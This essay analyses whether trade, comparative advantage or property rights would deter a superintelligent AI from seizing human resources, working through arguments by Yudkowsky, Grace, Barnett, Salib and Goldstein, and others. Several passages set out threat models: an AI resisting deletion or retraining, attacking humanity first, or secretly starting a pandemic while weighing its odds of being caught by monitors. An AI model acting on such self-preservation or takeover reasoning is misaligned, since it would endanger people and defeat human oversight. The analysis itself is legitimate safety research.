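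Yudkowsky says that planning for people to buy the sunlight is like planning to get the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of pleasure from the Oreo, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less somewhere else. A superintelligence could use Earth's sunlight itself, so people would have to turn the light into something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. In terms of the earlier inequality, he is saying that *G*, the gains from trade, would be smaller than *R*, what the seized sunlight would add.

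He adds that the human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep everyone alive. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it could look after them with very little energy, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Needing so little energy wouldn't help people if it didn't care about them at all.

A small prize does make a risky attack less attractive, though. Suppose an AI had all the rest of the Sun's output and would lose it if an attack on Earth failed. Even if the attack used no resources and people had nothing to sell, the AI would gain on average only if the chance of failure were below one in 2.2 billion. So Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on people having no way to threaten the AI. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that has already enclosed most of the Sun, since it could darken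 Earth just by enclosing the rest. An AI that was still fighting people for its first few power stations would face real risks, but the power stations would also be a far larger share of what it stood to own.

The same dispute arose over Krier's tool in November 2025. A critic read it as endorsing the idea that comparative advantage would protect people in an age of superintelligence. He objected that strong groups have often found it more profitable to rob or enslave weaker ones than to trade with them, and that AIs can multiply, whereas the tool fixes their number at ten. A defender replied that Krier meant AGI, not superintelligence. The critic pointed out that the tool also had a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGIs were a thousand times better than people at research.

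Krier has said that comparative advantage won't be enough to make AI turn out well. The argument about the tool also continued as one about work. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* grew out of a later discussion with Krier about how powerful AI will affect the labour market. Its author had already argued that comparative advantage matters little once AGI is capable and cheap enough, and built a second tool to explore what happens to jobs before then. In this case, the jump from jobs to safety seems to have come mostly from the critic's reading.

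### How often people make the mistake

Critics of the trade argument seldom say who believes it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* attributes it to "some", and Yudkowsky has an imaginary objector ask the question about buying sunlight. The critic of Krier's tool said he had seen people claim outright that comparative advantage means everything will be fine, but another writer thought the critic was attacking a position nobody held.

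Nobody seems to have counted how many arguments stop at comparative advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) comes closest. It used a group of language models to identify the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. But the study sorts premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes and value judgements, so its totals can't show how many of the 87 optimistic conclusions relied on premises about trade.

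About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions in its whole collection rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise, and speakers left nearly a third of their claims about causes unstated. This matters when counting arguments that stop at comparative advantage. Someone who talks only about gains from trade may be taking it for granted that courts and armies will prevent theft, so the omission doesn't prove that they never thought of it.

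Surveys of sceptical arguments offer a little indirect evidence of how common the argument from trade is. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the three arguments they believe are most popular: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Trade isn't among them. The choice of those three was their judgement, but if trade were one of the main reasons people gave for dismissing the danger, its absence would be surprising. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) group sceptics' arguments by the type of mistake they see in each, such as assuming that there is plenty of time, but this doesn't show how often people make each mistake.

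The table below codes 13 arguments that use trade or property to reason about people's future with advanced AI. Most came from searches for writing about comparative advantage and AI. These include *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*, an article from the IC² Institute at the University of Texas that builds on Smith, and *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts. Mohseni's review of the field is the source for three more, by the economist Robin Hanson, the writer Matthew Barnett, and the legal scholar Peter Salib with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Their rows follow Mohseni's summaries. An argument "weighs seizure" if it considers whether the AI would do better by using force.

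| Argument | Claim | Trade compared with | Weighs seizure? | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Jobs | AI doing the work itself | No | Computing stays scarce and people own the AI |
| Krier's tool | Jobs | AI doing the work itself | No | The number of AIs is fixed |
| Econlib | Jobs | AI doing the work itself | No | Computing stays scarce |
| IC² Institute | Jobs | Doing the work oneself | No | None beyond Smith's |
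| *Comparative advantage of humans and AI* | Jobs | Hiring a machine | No | Some customers prefer people |
| Commenter on Goertzel | Safety | AI doing the work itself | No | None |
| Prime-number proposal | Safety | AI doing the work itself | No | The AI's goal has no limit |
| Grace | Safety | Extermination | Partly | AI and people can communicate |
| Hanson | Safety | No explicit comparison | Partly | Everyone accepts the same law |
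| Barnett | Safety | Conflict | Yes | People are cheap to satisfy |
| Salib and Goldstein | Safety | Conflict | Yes | AIs have legal rights and still need people |
| Thompson | Safety | Theft | Yes | Rival AIs, a stake in human output, or output people can withhold |
| Gans | Safety | Taking by force | Yes | An AI can gain power only by creating a rival |

Seizure isn't weighed in any of the five arguments about jobs, which is not a flaw, because they aren't offered as evidence that people will be safe. Of the eight arguments about safety, it is weighed in four and partly weighed in two. Grace compares making a deal with ants to killing them, which is close to the right comparison, but says little about the value of what the ants own. Hanson relies on law to rule out seizure and doesn't compare its profits with those of trade.

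That leaves two arguments, the comment and the prime-number proposal, that go straight from comparative advantage to safety. In both cases the person making the argument gave up much of it when someone objected.

Two out of 13 is not an estimate of how common the mistake is, because searches favour texts that use the words "comparative advantage" and miss podcasts, conversations and most social media. Researchers also cite developed arguments more than careless ones, so following citations turns up too many developed ones. The coding is open to dispute as well. Counting both "partly" rows as failures would give four out of 13, or half of the arguments about safety.

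Both clear cases of the mistake in the table are forum contributions. That is consistent with the mistake being more common in short posts than in developed arguments for peace, but two cases can't establish much. The evidence suggests that the mistake is not especially common among readers who stretch somebody else's argument about jobs. The IC² Institute does make Smith's argument sound more certain than he did. Smith thinks good jobs for most people are possible and perhaps likely, while the institute describes him as arguing that people "will not struggle to find work", but this is still a claim about work. A reader who commented on Smith's repost at Noahpinion was less reassured than Smith, and asked why an AI that could choose its own tasks wouldn't choose to eliminate potential competitors. The clearest example of someone treating an argument about jobs as one about safety is the critic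 of Krier's tool, who did it in order to attack it.

### Why power alone doesn't settle it

People who reject the trade argument sometimes replace it with an equally incomplete one, that an AI far stronger than people will simply take what it wants. Thompson calls it conventional wisdom that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those people want it to have) will destroy humanity, but he thinks the economics is less one-sided.

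Power raises *q*, the chance that an attack succeeds. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, even an attack that is certain to succeed isn't worthwhile if the seized resources add too little. An argument that an AI will rob people therefore needs premises about how much their resources and cooperation are worth to it, and how much damage the robbery would do.

Ants come up often in these debates, including in the attack on Krier's tool. People are vastly more powerful than ants and don't trade with them. But Grace thinks the main obstacle is that nobody can make an ant an offer, so power may not be the reason. An ant's labour may also be worth very little, and its nest is usually worth less. With so many possible explanations, the example doesn't show that greater power is enough to end trade. European settlers in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans and also took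 their land, so a large advantage in power didn't force them to choose between trading and taking.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to a complete argument. It holds that negotiation depends on a balance of power, and asks what happens when one side can find a way to destroy the other with high certainty. That question concerns only *q*, but the paper also compares AI to an invasive species. Developers design AI to do the things people do, so AI and people would compete for the same place in the world, unlike predators and prey, which live in different ways. If that is right, *G* would be small because people would have little to sell that the AI couldn't produce itself, and *R* would be large because the AI would have a use for much of what people own. Together with overwhelming power, that is enough to make taking worthwhile.

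Restraint between unequal countries is weak evidence that those conditions would hold. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that even if the United States would gain from invading Britain, its leaders would have great trouble persuading American elites and voters to support it. Thousands of copies of one AI with a single goal might not need to persuade anyone.

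## The case that force costs more than trade

Katja Grace and Matthew Barnett defend trade by comparing it with force. Grace argues that much of what a weaker party has to offer is skill, which a stronger party can't get by killing the weaker one. Barnett argues that a rational agent uses the most efficient means to its goal, and that this will usually be a deal. Neither argument depends on the weaker party being able to win a fight.

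### Skills that nobody can carry off

People who say "we don't trade with ants" usually mean that humans are powerful enough to take whatever ants have. Grace replies in an essay for AI Impacts that ants have almost nothing to take. Killing a colony yields its dirt and a little food that came from our kitchens. The ants' valuable asset is their work, which we can't get by killing them.

She lists 19 things ants could do. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check inside walls for leaks and smoke, or carry adhesive to a crack. They could tunnel a path for a garden pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden. People have used ants to control farm pests since about AD 400.

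Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants, each eating 2 milligrams of food a day, would need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the payment to $5 a day to draw them away from foraging. For that, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria. She guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall there each day, and a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour, so if the floor takes half an hour, hiring ants instead would save the cafeteria $12.50 a day.

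With ants, *R* (what seized resources would add) is close to zero and *G* (the gains from trade) could be positive, in which case we would gain more from trade than from seizure even if we were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting. Grace thinks we miss out on those gains because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, so she concludes that the main reason we don't trade with ants won't apply.

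Commenters replied that ants lack concepts as well as language. An ant sent to spy on a shipyard couldn't report a new submarine, because it has no idea what a submarine is. People might likewise lack concepts that an AI needed its workers to have. Grace answers that simple deals need very few concepts, and that even "go over there and we won't kill you" would help both ants and people. That seems right, but people who lacked the concepts for more complex deals could make only simple ones.

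She also concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. But AI could become very powerful before then, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. Her essay makes a good case that a powerless creature can still be useful, but it doesn't try to show that people will stay useful.

### Land without the people

The economist Garett Jones suggested that powerful countries' restraint towards weak ones is evidence against an AI catastrophe. In response, *AGI & War* agrees that conquest is a bad deal today, because most of a country's value is in its people. If the United States seized Mexico, it would lose a trading partner and have a population that is hard to control.

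The post argues that AI will change this by doing people's work. Wages will fall to the cost of running an AI, so people will live off their property, which is much easier to steal than labour.

To illustrate how large the change could be, suppose a weaker country produces 100 a year. If invaders drove its people out and had nobody to replace them, its land and machines would yield only 20, so *R* would be 20. If the invaders had AI workers that could do all the same jobs for 10 a year, *R* would be 90. *AGI & War* adds that the conqueror needn't give up trade, because it could fill Mexico with copies of its own AI and trade with them. *R* would then include whatever trade had been bringing in.

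So Grace's argument can give a reason not to use force against skilled people for as long as replacing them costs more than paying them, but it gives no reason to leave them their fields or sunlight. *AGI & War* is too quick to treat all property as easy to steal, though. A field survives most wars, but a chip factory might not, and its owners could destroy it before it was captured.

Force can also make others do some kinds of work. It fails with ants because they can't understand threats. People can, so the ability to communicate, which Grace counts in favour of trade, also makes coercion possible. Commenters on her essay pointed out that dogs understand much of what we tell them, yet we own and breed them without negotiating with them. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. Forced labour certainly produces something, though how much it yields compared with paid labour is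 a historical question.

### The bees' usefulness

An online essay on power-seeking AI compares people to bees. Humans could probably wipe out bees if they thought it worth the trouble, but they have a selfish reason to keep them alive because bees pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. The essay imagines bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC warning that *Homo sapiens* might one day destroy them. It argues that they would have been right about the danger but would have given it too much weight, especially if they understood pollination. An AI might keep people alive for similar reasons, perhaps even for a benefit it expected to want only later.

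The essay admits that this could amount to farming people, and suggests that being farmed might not be a catastrophe. For comparison, beekeepers take the honey and leave cheaper syrup in its place, calm the hive with smoke, truck it to wherever a crop is flowering, and kill queens that don't suit them. That is closer to compelling or taxing the weaker party than to trading with it. Beekeepers have good reason not to exterminate useful bees, but the bees still have no say in how much honey they keep.

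Usefulness hasn't reliably protected wild bees either. Only half of the bumblebee species that lived in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013. One likely reason is that a farmer who ploughs up a meadow gets the whole field, while other people bear most of the loss of pollination. AIs could face the same incentives if each gained a little from people's work and could gain much more by taking a particular piece of land.

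The essay gives another reason why power alone doesn't make force the better choice: greater ability makes it easier to eradicate another party, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it.

### Paying mosquitoes

Barnett works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI models. He made a similar argument about mosquitoes in reply to the critic of Krier's comparative-advantage tool. Barnett imagines people offering mosquitoes a large supply of stored blood if they stop biting humans. For most species, the blood could come from cattle or pigs. Wiping mosquitoes out would be a huge job and damage the environment, so he thinks supplying blood would be cheaper, even for people who placed no value on mosquitoes' lives. The deal doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't make agreements.

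Barnett argues that a rational agent looks for the cheapest way to get what it wants, so showing that an AI could exterminate people doesn't show that it would. Anyone who says that technology will eventually make extermination cheaper than a deal has to explain why the same technology won't cut the cost of a deal just as fast.

The critic answered that a superintelligence would pay only once to get rid of people and would then have their land and energy indefinitely, whereas a deal with mosquitoes means supplying blood every year. With a discount factor of 0.95, blood that costs 1 a year has a total discounted cost of 20, so eradication is cheaper if it costs less than 20. For a more patient buyer, with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100. The objection is weaker if blood keeps getting cheaper. If its price fell by 10% a year, the total at a discount factor of 0.95 would be only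 about 7.

Barnett is right that equal progress doesn't change which option is cheaper, as long as cost is all that matters. If eradication costs 30 and a lifetime of blood costs 20, a tenfold improvement in both lowers the costs to 3 and 2, and blood is still cheaper.

Mosquitoes don't own anything people want, but suppose that clearing them out also freed land worth 5 in total. Before the improvement, eradication would cost 30 and bring in 5, a net cost of 25, so people would still pay the 20 for blood. Afterwards, eradication would cost 3 and bring in 5, a profit of 2, while the deal would cost 2. The choice reverses even though force and trade have become cheaper at the same rate, because the land is worth as much as before. So when the weaker party holds something valuable, the critic doesn't need to show that force will get cheaper faster than trade.

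The critic also objected that the mosquitoes' side of the bargain is only to stop doing harm. Eradication would stop the biting too, so it would get people everything the deal would, whereas killing a baker doesn't get you any bread. A party that sells only its own restraint is safe as long as getting rid of it costs more than paying it. Grace's list includes one such service, since she suggests paying ants to leave our houses before we go to the trouble of killing them. A commenter thought people would see such an offer from ants as extortion. The commenter thought people might pay ants to leave an empty building plot, but the nest could be worth more to the ants than the owner would save by not exterminating them, in which case no price would suit both sides.

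People might be able to offer an AI restraint in trade, such as agreeing not to cut its power lines or build a rival. This leverage lasts only while they can still do those things.

Barnett said his only aim in the exchange was to refute the idea that a vastly more powerful party always does best by wiping out the weaker one. The mosquitoes are a fair counterexample. He didn't extend the example to AI there, saying that he and his critics had very different ideas about what future AIs would be like.

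### An AI with wages to spend

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues for giving AIs some legal rights, such as the right to own property. In the discussion that followed, he imagined an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or fights, it risks imprisonment or deactivation, and a deactivated AI can't make or buy paperclips. If the law lets it earn money, it can take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. He accepts that this incentive wouldn't work on an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, but he thinks few AIs would have such a goal.

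A critic in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* replied that an AI will get more paperclips if it can own property, and may get even more if it can also secretly start a pandemic. In the critic's example, the AI's human business partners manage their part badly. The AI could double its net worth if they fell ill and died, and it has a 40% chance of getting caught.

If the AI would lose everything when caught, stealing gives it a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. On average it would end up with 1.2 times what it started with, so staying honest is better only if honest business would raise its wealth by more than 20%. A legal income gives the AI more to lose and something to gain by behaving, but it doesn't remove the temptation to steal. The result depends heavily on how good people are at catching it.

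Barnett answers that in the near future, people will still control most of the physical world, a pandemic would cause a recession, and the survivors would retaliate. Later, he argues, AIs will find it easier to harm people but will have less reason to, because people will matter less. He compares people in that later period to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans.

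The comparison treats people only as obstacles and leaves out the fact that they may own things others want. For example, hunter-gatherers who threaten nobody can still live on land that a mining company wants.

Barnett could reply that people's property will be a tiny share of what AIs own by then. But as with Earth's share of the sunlight, a small prize deters an attack only if the attacker would lose a lot by failing. Suppose an AI has an income of 100 a year, taking people's property would add 1, and the gains from trade and the resources needed to attack are both negligible. The AI needs a better than 99% chance of success if it would lose everything by failing, but only better than even odds if it would lose 1 a year. People who own so little might be too weak to impose the larger loss themselves. Guive Assadi suggests in *The case for AI property rights* that other AIs would have reason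 to object, since each would worry about being robbed next.

Barnett also considers what happens to wild animals when people clear a forest. The people have no quarrel with the animals, but protecting them would be expensive. He expects humans to fare better with AIs than animals have with humans, for three reasons. Humans can negotiate and sign contracts. AIs may want to protect less capable agents because they will one day be obsolete themselves. And humans may be able to upgrade their own minds. The ability to negotiate makes humans cheaper to deal with than animals, but it doesn't make the land they live on less valuable.

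In more recent comments, Barnett says he objects to AIs seizing power by force, but has far fewer objections to people gradually handing it over through law and trade. He expects people to live on interest, dividends, sales of assets, welfare, charity and help from relatives, plus some jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. When someone asked him about AIs legally buying up farmland until people can't feed themselves, he agreed this would be bad but thought it unlikely, because AI would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy.

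Grace's argument applies only weakly to people in that future. They would have few skills to sell, and AIs would mostly be paying them for land, power and shares in companies, which an AI could use just as well without them. Barnett's case would then depend almost entirely on force being risky or taking a lot of resources. If force became safe and took few resources, the gains from trading with these owners would give AIs little reason not to rob them.

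### What measurements would help

Most of these disagreements are about the size of particular terms in the inequality, and some of those are measurable, at least roughly.

| Question in dispute | Terms | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people's skills be had without their consent? | *R* | How much people produce under compulsion compared with pay, especially in work that is hard to supervise |
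| Would machines be cheaper than people? | *G*, *R* | The land and energy a machine needs to do a job, compared with what it takes to support a person |
| How valuable is property without its owners? | *R* | What farms, mines and power stations yield with no people working in them |
| Will progress favour deals or force? | *G*, *C*, *R* | How fast the cost of each is falling, and whether the value of land and energy is falling too |
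| Would an AI get away with it? | *q*, *F* | How often monitors catch AIs that break rules in secret, and what the AIs lose when caught |

The third question may be the easiest to make progress on, because companies are already automating mines and farms. Land prices would be a less reliable guide. A plot in central London is expensive mainly because millions of people are nearby, and it would lose most of its value if they disappeared. A sunny stretch of desert with a good power connection would be worth about as much to an AI with or without people.

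## The case for giving AI systems property and contract rights

Barnett's paperclip AI has a reason to obey the law once it has wages to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build a formal argument on a similar idea. They propose that the law let sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their argument depends on whether an AI would expect to gain more from years of ordinary commerce than from one successful attack. Since their aim is to keep people alive, they don't need to show that AIs are conscious or can suffer.

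### How ownership could lead to war

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can retrain or delete it at will. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company will want the replacement. The AI can't achieve its goals after the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and the courts will side with the company. The AI therefore has to worry about anyone who might help the company, and its safest course may be to disable them all at once. People who foresee this have a reason to attack first.

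Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and AIs attack by permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back. So, as in any prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

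The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects some assumptions. The winner can use the loser's resources, though fighting destroys part of them. Attacking is better than defending, and war is most destructive when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would give a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

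### Why threats and basic protections fall short

Threatening to punish an AI for bad behaviour adds little deterrence if it already expects its owner to delete it. A right not to be deleted might work better. Suppose such protections guarantee an obedient AI 1,500 and leave people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would bring it 1,000. People also prefer making it work for them to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

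This peace is fragile. A workable division exists only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Peace also requires people to keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone out of kindness, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

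Such protections also make people poorer by whatever amount they make the AI richer, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that people would keep honouring them.

### Many small contracts

Trade can make both sides richer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller have 1 each if they don't trade and 3 each if they do. Without enforceable contracts, either could get 5 by cheating a partner who kept their side of the bargain, so neither risks going first. If a court can make the cheater pay compensation and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word.

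An AI and a person could make the same sort of deal. The AI might want computing time to pursue a goal of its own and offer to design a vaccine in return.

Nobody could enforce a single treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other. If an AI broke the treaty by wiping out humanity, there would be no judge left to hear the case and nobody to bring it. If one side broke a contract for computing time, the courts would still be there to enforce it. Small contracts also let each side acquire what it wants a little at a time, so neither has to seize everything to get some of it.

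Contract rights are of little use to an AI that can't also own property and sue. If it couldn't own property, its maker could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue, a customer could demand its labour by threatening to smash its servers. Salib told Filan in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 44) that an AI would also need protection from being switched off at will and from an owner with a claim on all its time.

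Filan asked whether reputation could replace legal enforcement, since most companies deal honestly with customers who would never bother to sue. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, but thought it works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly. Reputation also builds on law. If an AI had a digital wallet today, the AI's owner could empty it without breaking any rule.

The last step combines trade with the option of attacking. In each round, the two sides can trade, which gives each a payoff of 3, or one can attack, which ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. If both expect to trade for at least that long, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

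### How patient the two sides must be

In that total, a trade in the thousandth round counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds were needed. That holds only if the parties are very patient. With a discount factor of *d*, receiving 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade is worth 6,000 and overtakes an attack after about 3,580 rounds. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

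This requirement is more demanding the longer a round lasts. In Salib's description to Filan, the two sides wake up every day and decide whether to fight or trade. With daily rounds, a factor of 0.9994 means valuing a payoff a year from now at about 80% of one today, which doesn't take unusual patience. With yearly rounds, it means accepting an annual interest rate of 0.06%.

The gap is so wide because 3 a day comes to 1,095 a year, over a fifth of what an attacker would get. The important quantity is therefore the value of a year of trade relative to the gain from an attack, and the model doesn't determine it.

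Anything that might end trade early has the same effect as impatience. If each round has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient AI can expect only about 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in total. A better model might end trade early. Filan observed that an AI would have a "shelf life" if companies kept building more capable ones, and Salib suggested that people might have to promise not to keep creating competitors for it.

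### The last round

Salib and Goldstein support their result with a smaller game that lasts three rounds. A round of cooperation brings each side 4. A one-sided attack brings the attacker 10, and a mutual attack brings each side 2. Three rounds of cooperation bring each side 12, which is more than the 10 from a one-sided attack.

This works only because an attacker's 10 replaces everything it has earned so far, which is hard to justify. An AI that wants to find prime numbers, for example, doesn't lose the ones it has already found when it goes to war. If it keeps the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third brings its total to 18, compared with 12 for trading again. People face the same choice, so both sides attack in the last round. Knowing that, each does better by attacking in the second round and, by the same reasoning, in the first, so both end up with 2.

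So an attacker's restraint depends on the trade still to come. In the main game, an AI with 500 rounds left would compare 1,500 from trade with 5,000 from an attack, regardless of how much it had already earned.

Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Salib told Filan that if people and AIs could both foresee a date when trade would no longer be worthwhile, they would probably fight now. Filan wondered whether people should therefore avoid finding out how long their work will stay valuable, or at least not tell the AIs. Salib took the suggestion seriously but thought knowing more would probably help, because people could use the knowledge to steer towards a future in which trade lasts.

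### What an attacker would win

Salib and Goldstein don't say whether the figure of 5,000 includes what the captured resources will later produce. They say the winner takes whatever resources survive the fighting, and they contrast trade with grabbing a share of "the limited value that exists today".

If the 5,000 already includes the value of what the resources will produce later, as the price of a farm reflects its future harvests, the comparison with trade is fair. If it doesn't, trade may never catch up. Resources worth 5,000 need to yield only 0.06% a round to bring in 3, the same as trade, and the attacker would still have the resources. If rounds are daily, that is a return of 22% a year, which would be high for most assets. If rounds are yearly, it is only 0.06% a year, which almost any working power station would yield.

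The prize also stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. But people gain 3 a round from trade too. Some of that gain will be better health, which an AI can't seize, but some will be machines and buildings, which it can. If *d* is 0.9998, future trade is always worth 15,000 to the AI. If people saved one unit a round in a form the AI could seize, the prize would be worth more than future trade after 10,000 rounds, unless trade had grown as well. Trade can therefore raise both *R*, what the seized resources would add, and *G*, the gains from trade.

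Salib and Goldstein make the case for peace look weaker than it is by leaving out a payoff when they add trade to the game. In the original game, two sides that leave each other alone each get 3,000 from their own resources. In the version with trade, a peaceful party gets only what it earns by trading. If it also kept the 3,000, trade would have to make up a difference of only 2,000. That would take 667 rounds without discounting. With discounting, *d* would have to be above only 0.9985.

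### Peace that depends on expecting peace

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects the other to attack should attack too, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than 0. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. Their solution turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate only if it thinks the other will.

The more valuable trade is, the more suspicion it takes to start a war. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should attack when it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above about 0.1%. If trade is worth 10,000, it should attack only when it thinks that chance is above 83%.

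Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is also "risk dominant". In a game like this one, that means cooperating is the better choice for someone who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. With their payoffs, this requires trade to be worth more than 6,000, not just more than 5,000. They say cooperation is also risk dominant in their three-round game, but there attacking and cooperating both bring 6 on average, so neither is better.

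They think law could also show that people intend to trade, if people granted rights before AIs were able to attack. The gesture would be credible because people would be giving up some of what a weak AI produced when they could have kept all of it.

They also think rights granted too early would not be hard to take back, because people would unite against AIs that had done something terrifying. But an AI has less reason to be reassured by rights that people can withdraw so easily.

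### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein make their case only for moderately powerful AIs, a broad category around human-level ability. People can switch off a weaker AI. A much stronger one might defeat humans with almost no losses and not need their work. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first AI that people consider for rights is that powerful.

They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because even a losing side can destroy what the winner wants. They suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people.

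An AI might trade with people just to get their land or computers, but that trade would end once it had bought what it wanted. Lasting trade therefore requires human work to stay valuable, and Salib and Goldstein give several reasons why it might. Training data for some jobs may be scarce, and robots may be worse than people at delicate tasks. AIs that learn from human writing might even come to prefer that people do certain things. And as machines make most goods cheap, slower human services could take up a larger share of the economy, much as farming and manufacturing came to take up smaller shares in the twentieth century as they grew more productive.

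Once AIs are better than people at everything, the argument depends on Smith's point about scarce computing power. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI would have better uses for its chips and would therefore gain more from hiring people.

Like Smith, they accept that the argument fails if energy is the scarce input instead. They hope a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and end the shortage. It might, but until the reactors were running, it would still have a reason to take existing power stations.

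In the interview with Filan, Salib conceded that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If far more people wanted work than AIs needed, pay could fall almost to zero, and then, he said, "everybody dies". Filan also imagined a server room so intricate that explaining to a person how to sweep it would be more trouble for the AI than sweeping it itself. Salib agreed that such difficulties can prevent trade.

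Both problems undermine the assumption that each side gains 3 a round. If wages fell to subsistence, an AI might still profit from hiring people, but people would gain very little and have less reason to keep the peace. If instructing human workers took a lot of effort, the AI would gain less and have less reason not to attack.

### Who would build an AI they couldn't own?

Companies build AIs to profit from the AIs' work. Filan suggested that a law freeing the most capable AIs would in effect pause AI development, because nobody would pay to train them. Salib answered that an AI could owe its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until the investors had earned some maximum return, such as a hundred times what they put in.

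He acknowledged that a tax on an AI's dealings makes peace less valuable to it. If the tax took 15% of its gain from each trade, the AI would need 1,961 rounds instead of 1,667 to do better than it would by attacking.

Letting AIs own property would also make it possible to fine them. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without supervision, and might require them to report how they use computing power. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights and any right to copy themselves freely. These restrictions are meant to stop an AI from using its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needs peace. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much closer the breach brought the AI to escaping control.

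Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, takes the opposite approach and tries to make sure every autonomous system has an owner. If a system's maker can be traced, the maker would generally own it. If the maker can't be traced and the system runs on a large cloud provider's servers, it would go to the first person to gain access and take control. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for capturing a system if no one had enough incentive to do so otherwise.

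Fagan worries mainly about tax. A program with no known owner that filed people's tax returns might pay no tax itself, and so undercut human accountants and tax-paying software.

That rule seems sensible for one of Fagan's examples, a newsletter that keeps writing and sending itself after the record of its owner is lost. But for an AI that has its own goals and can plan, the same rule would reward anyone who captured it, and Salib and Goldstein expect that kind of threat to lead to war. Taxing an AI doesn't require it to have an owner either, since an AI with its own property could pay the tax itself.

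### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should care more about living under the same law as future robots than about sharing their values. He compares choosing what robots to create with choosing a country to move to. Most people would ask whether they could make a living there and be safe from theft and violence before they studied a survey of the inhabitants' values.

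Hanson expects that robots will eventually be so capable that people have few skills to offer them. People would then be like pensioners who have retired abroad, living on what they own and needing the locals to respect their property. What the locals wanted would matter little as long as they got it by trading.

His argument covers a case that Salib and Goldstein's doesn't, because his pensioners can be safe without any work to sell. But only the law protects them, and law needs an enforcer that the AIs can't overpower. A pensioner abroad can rely on the police being stronger than the neighbours. If AIs were stronger than any police force, or were the police, a court couldn't enforce either people's property rights against them or a peace treaty.

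Hanson answers that robots will need law to keep the peace among themselves. If they use the same law with people, breaking it to rob people would threaten the robots' own security.

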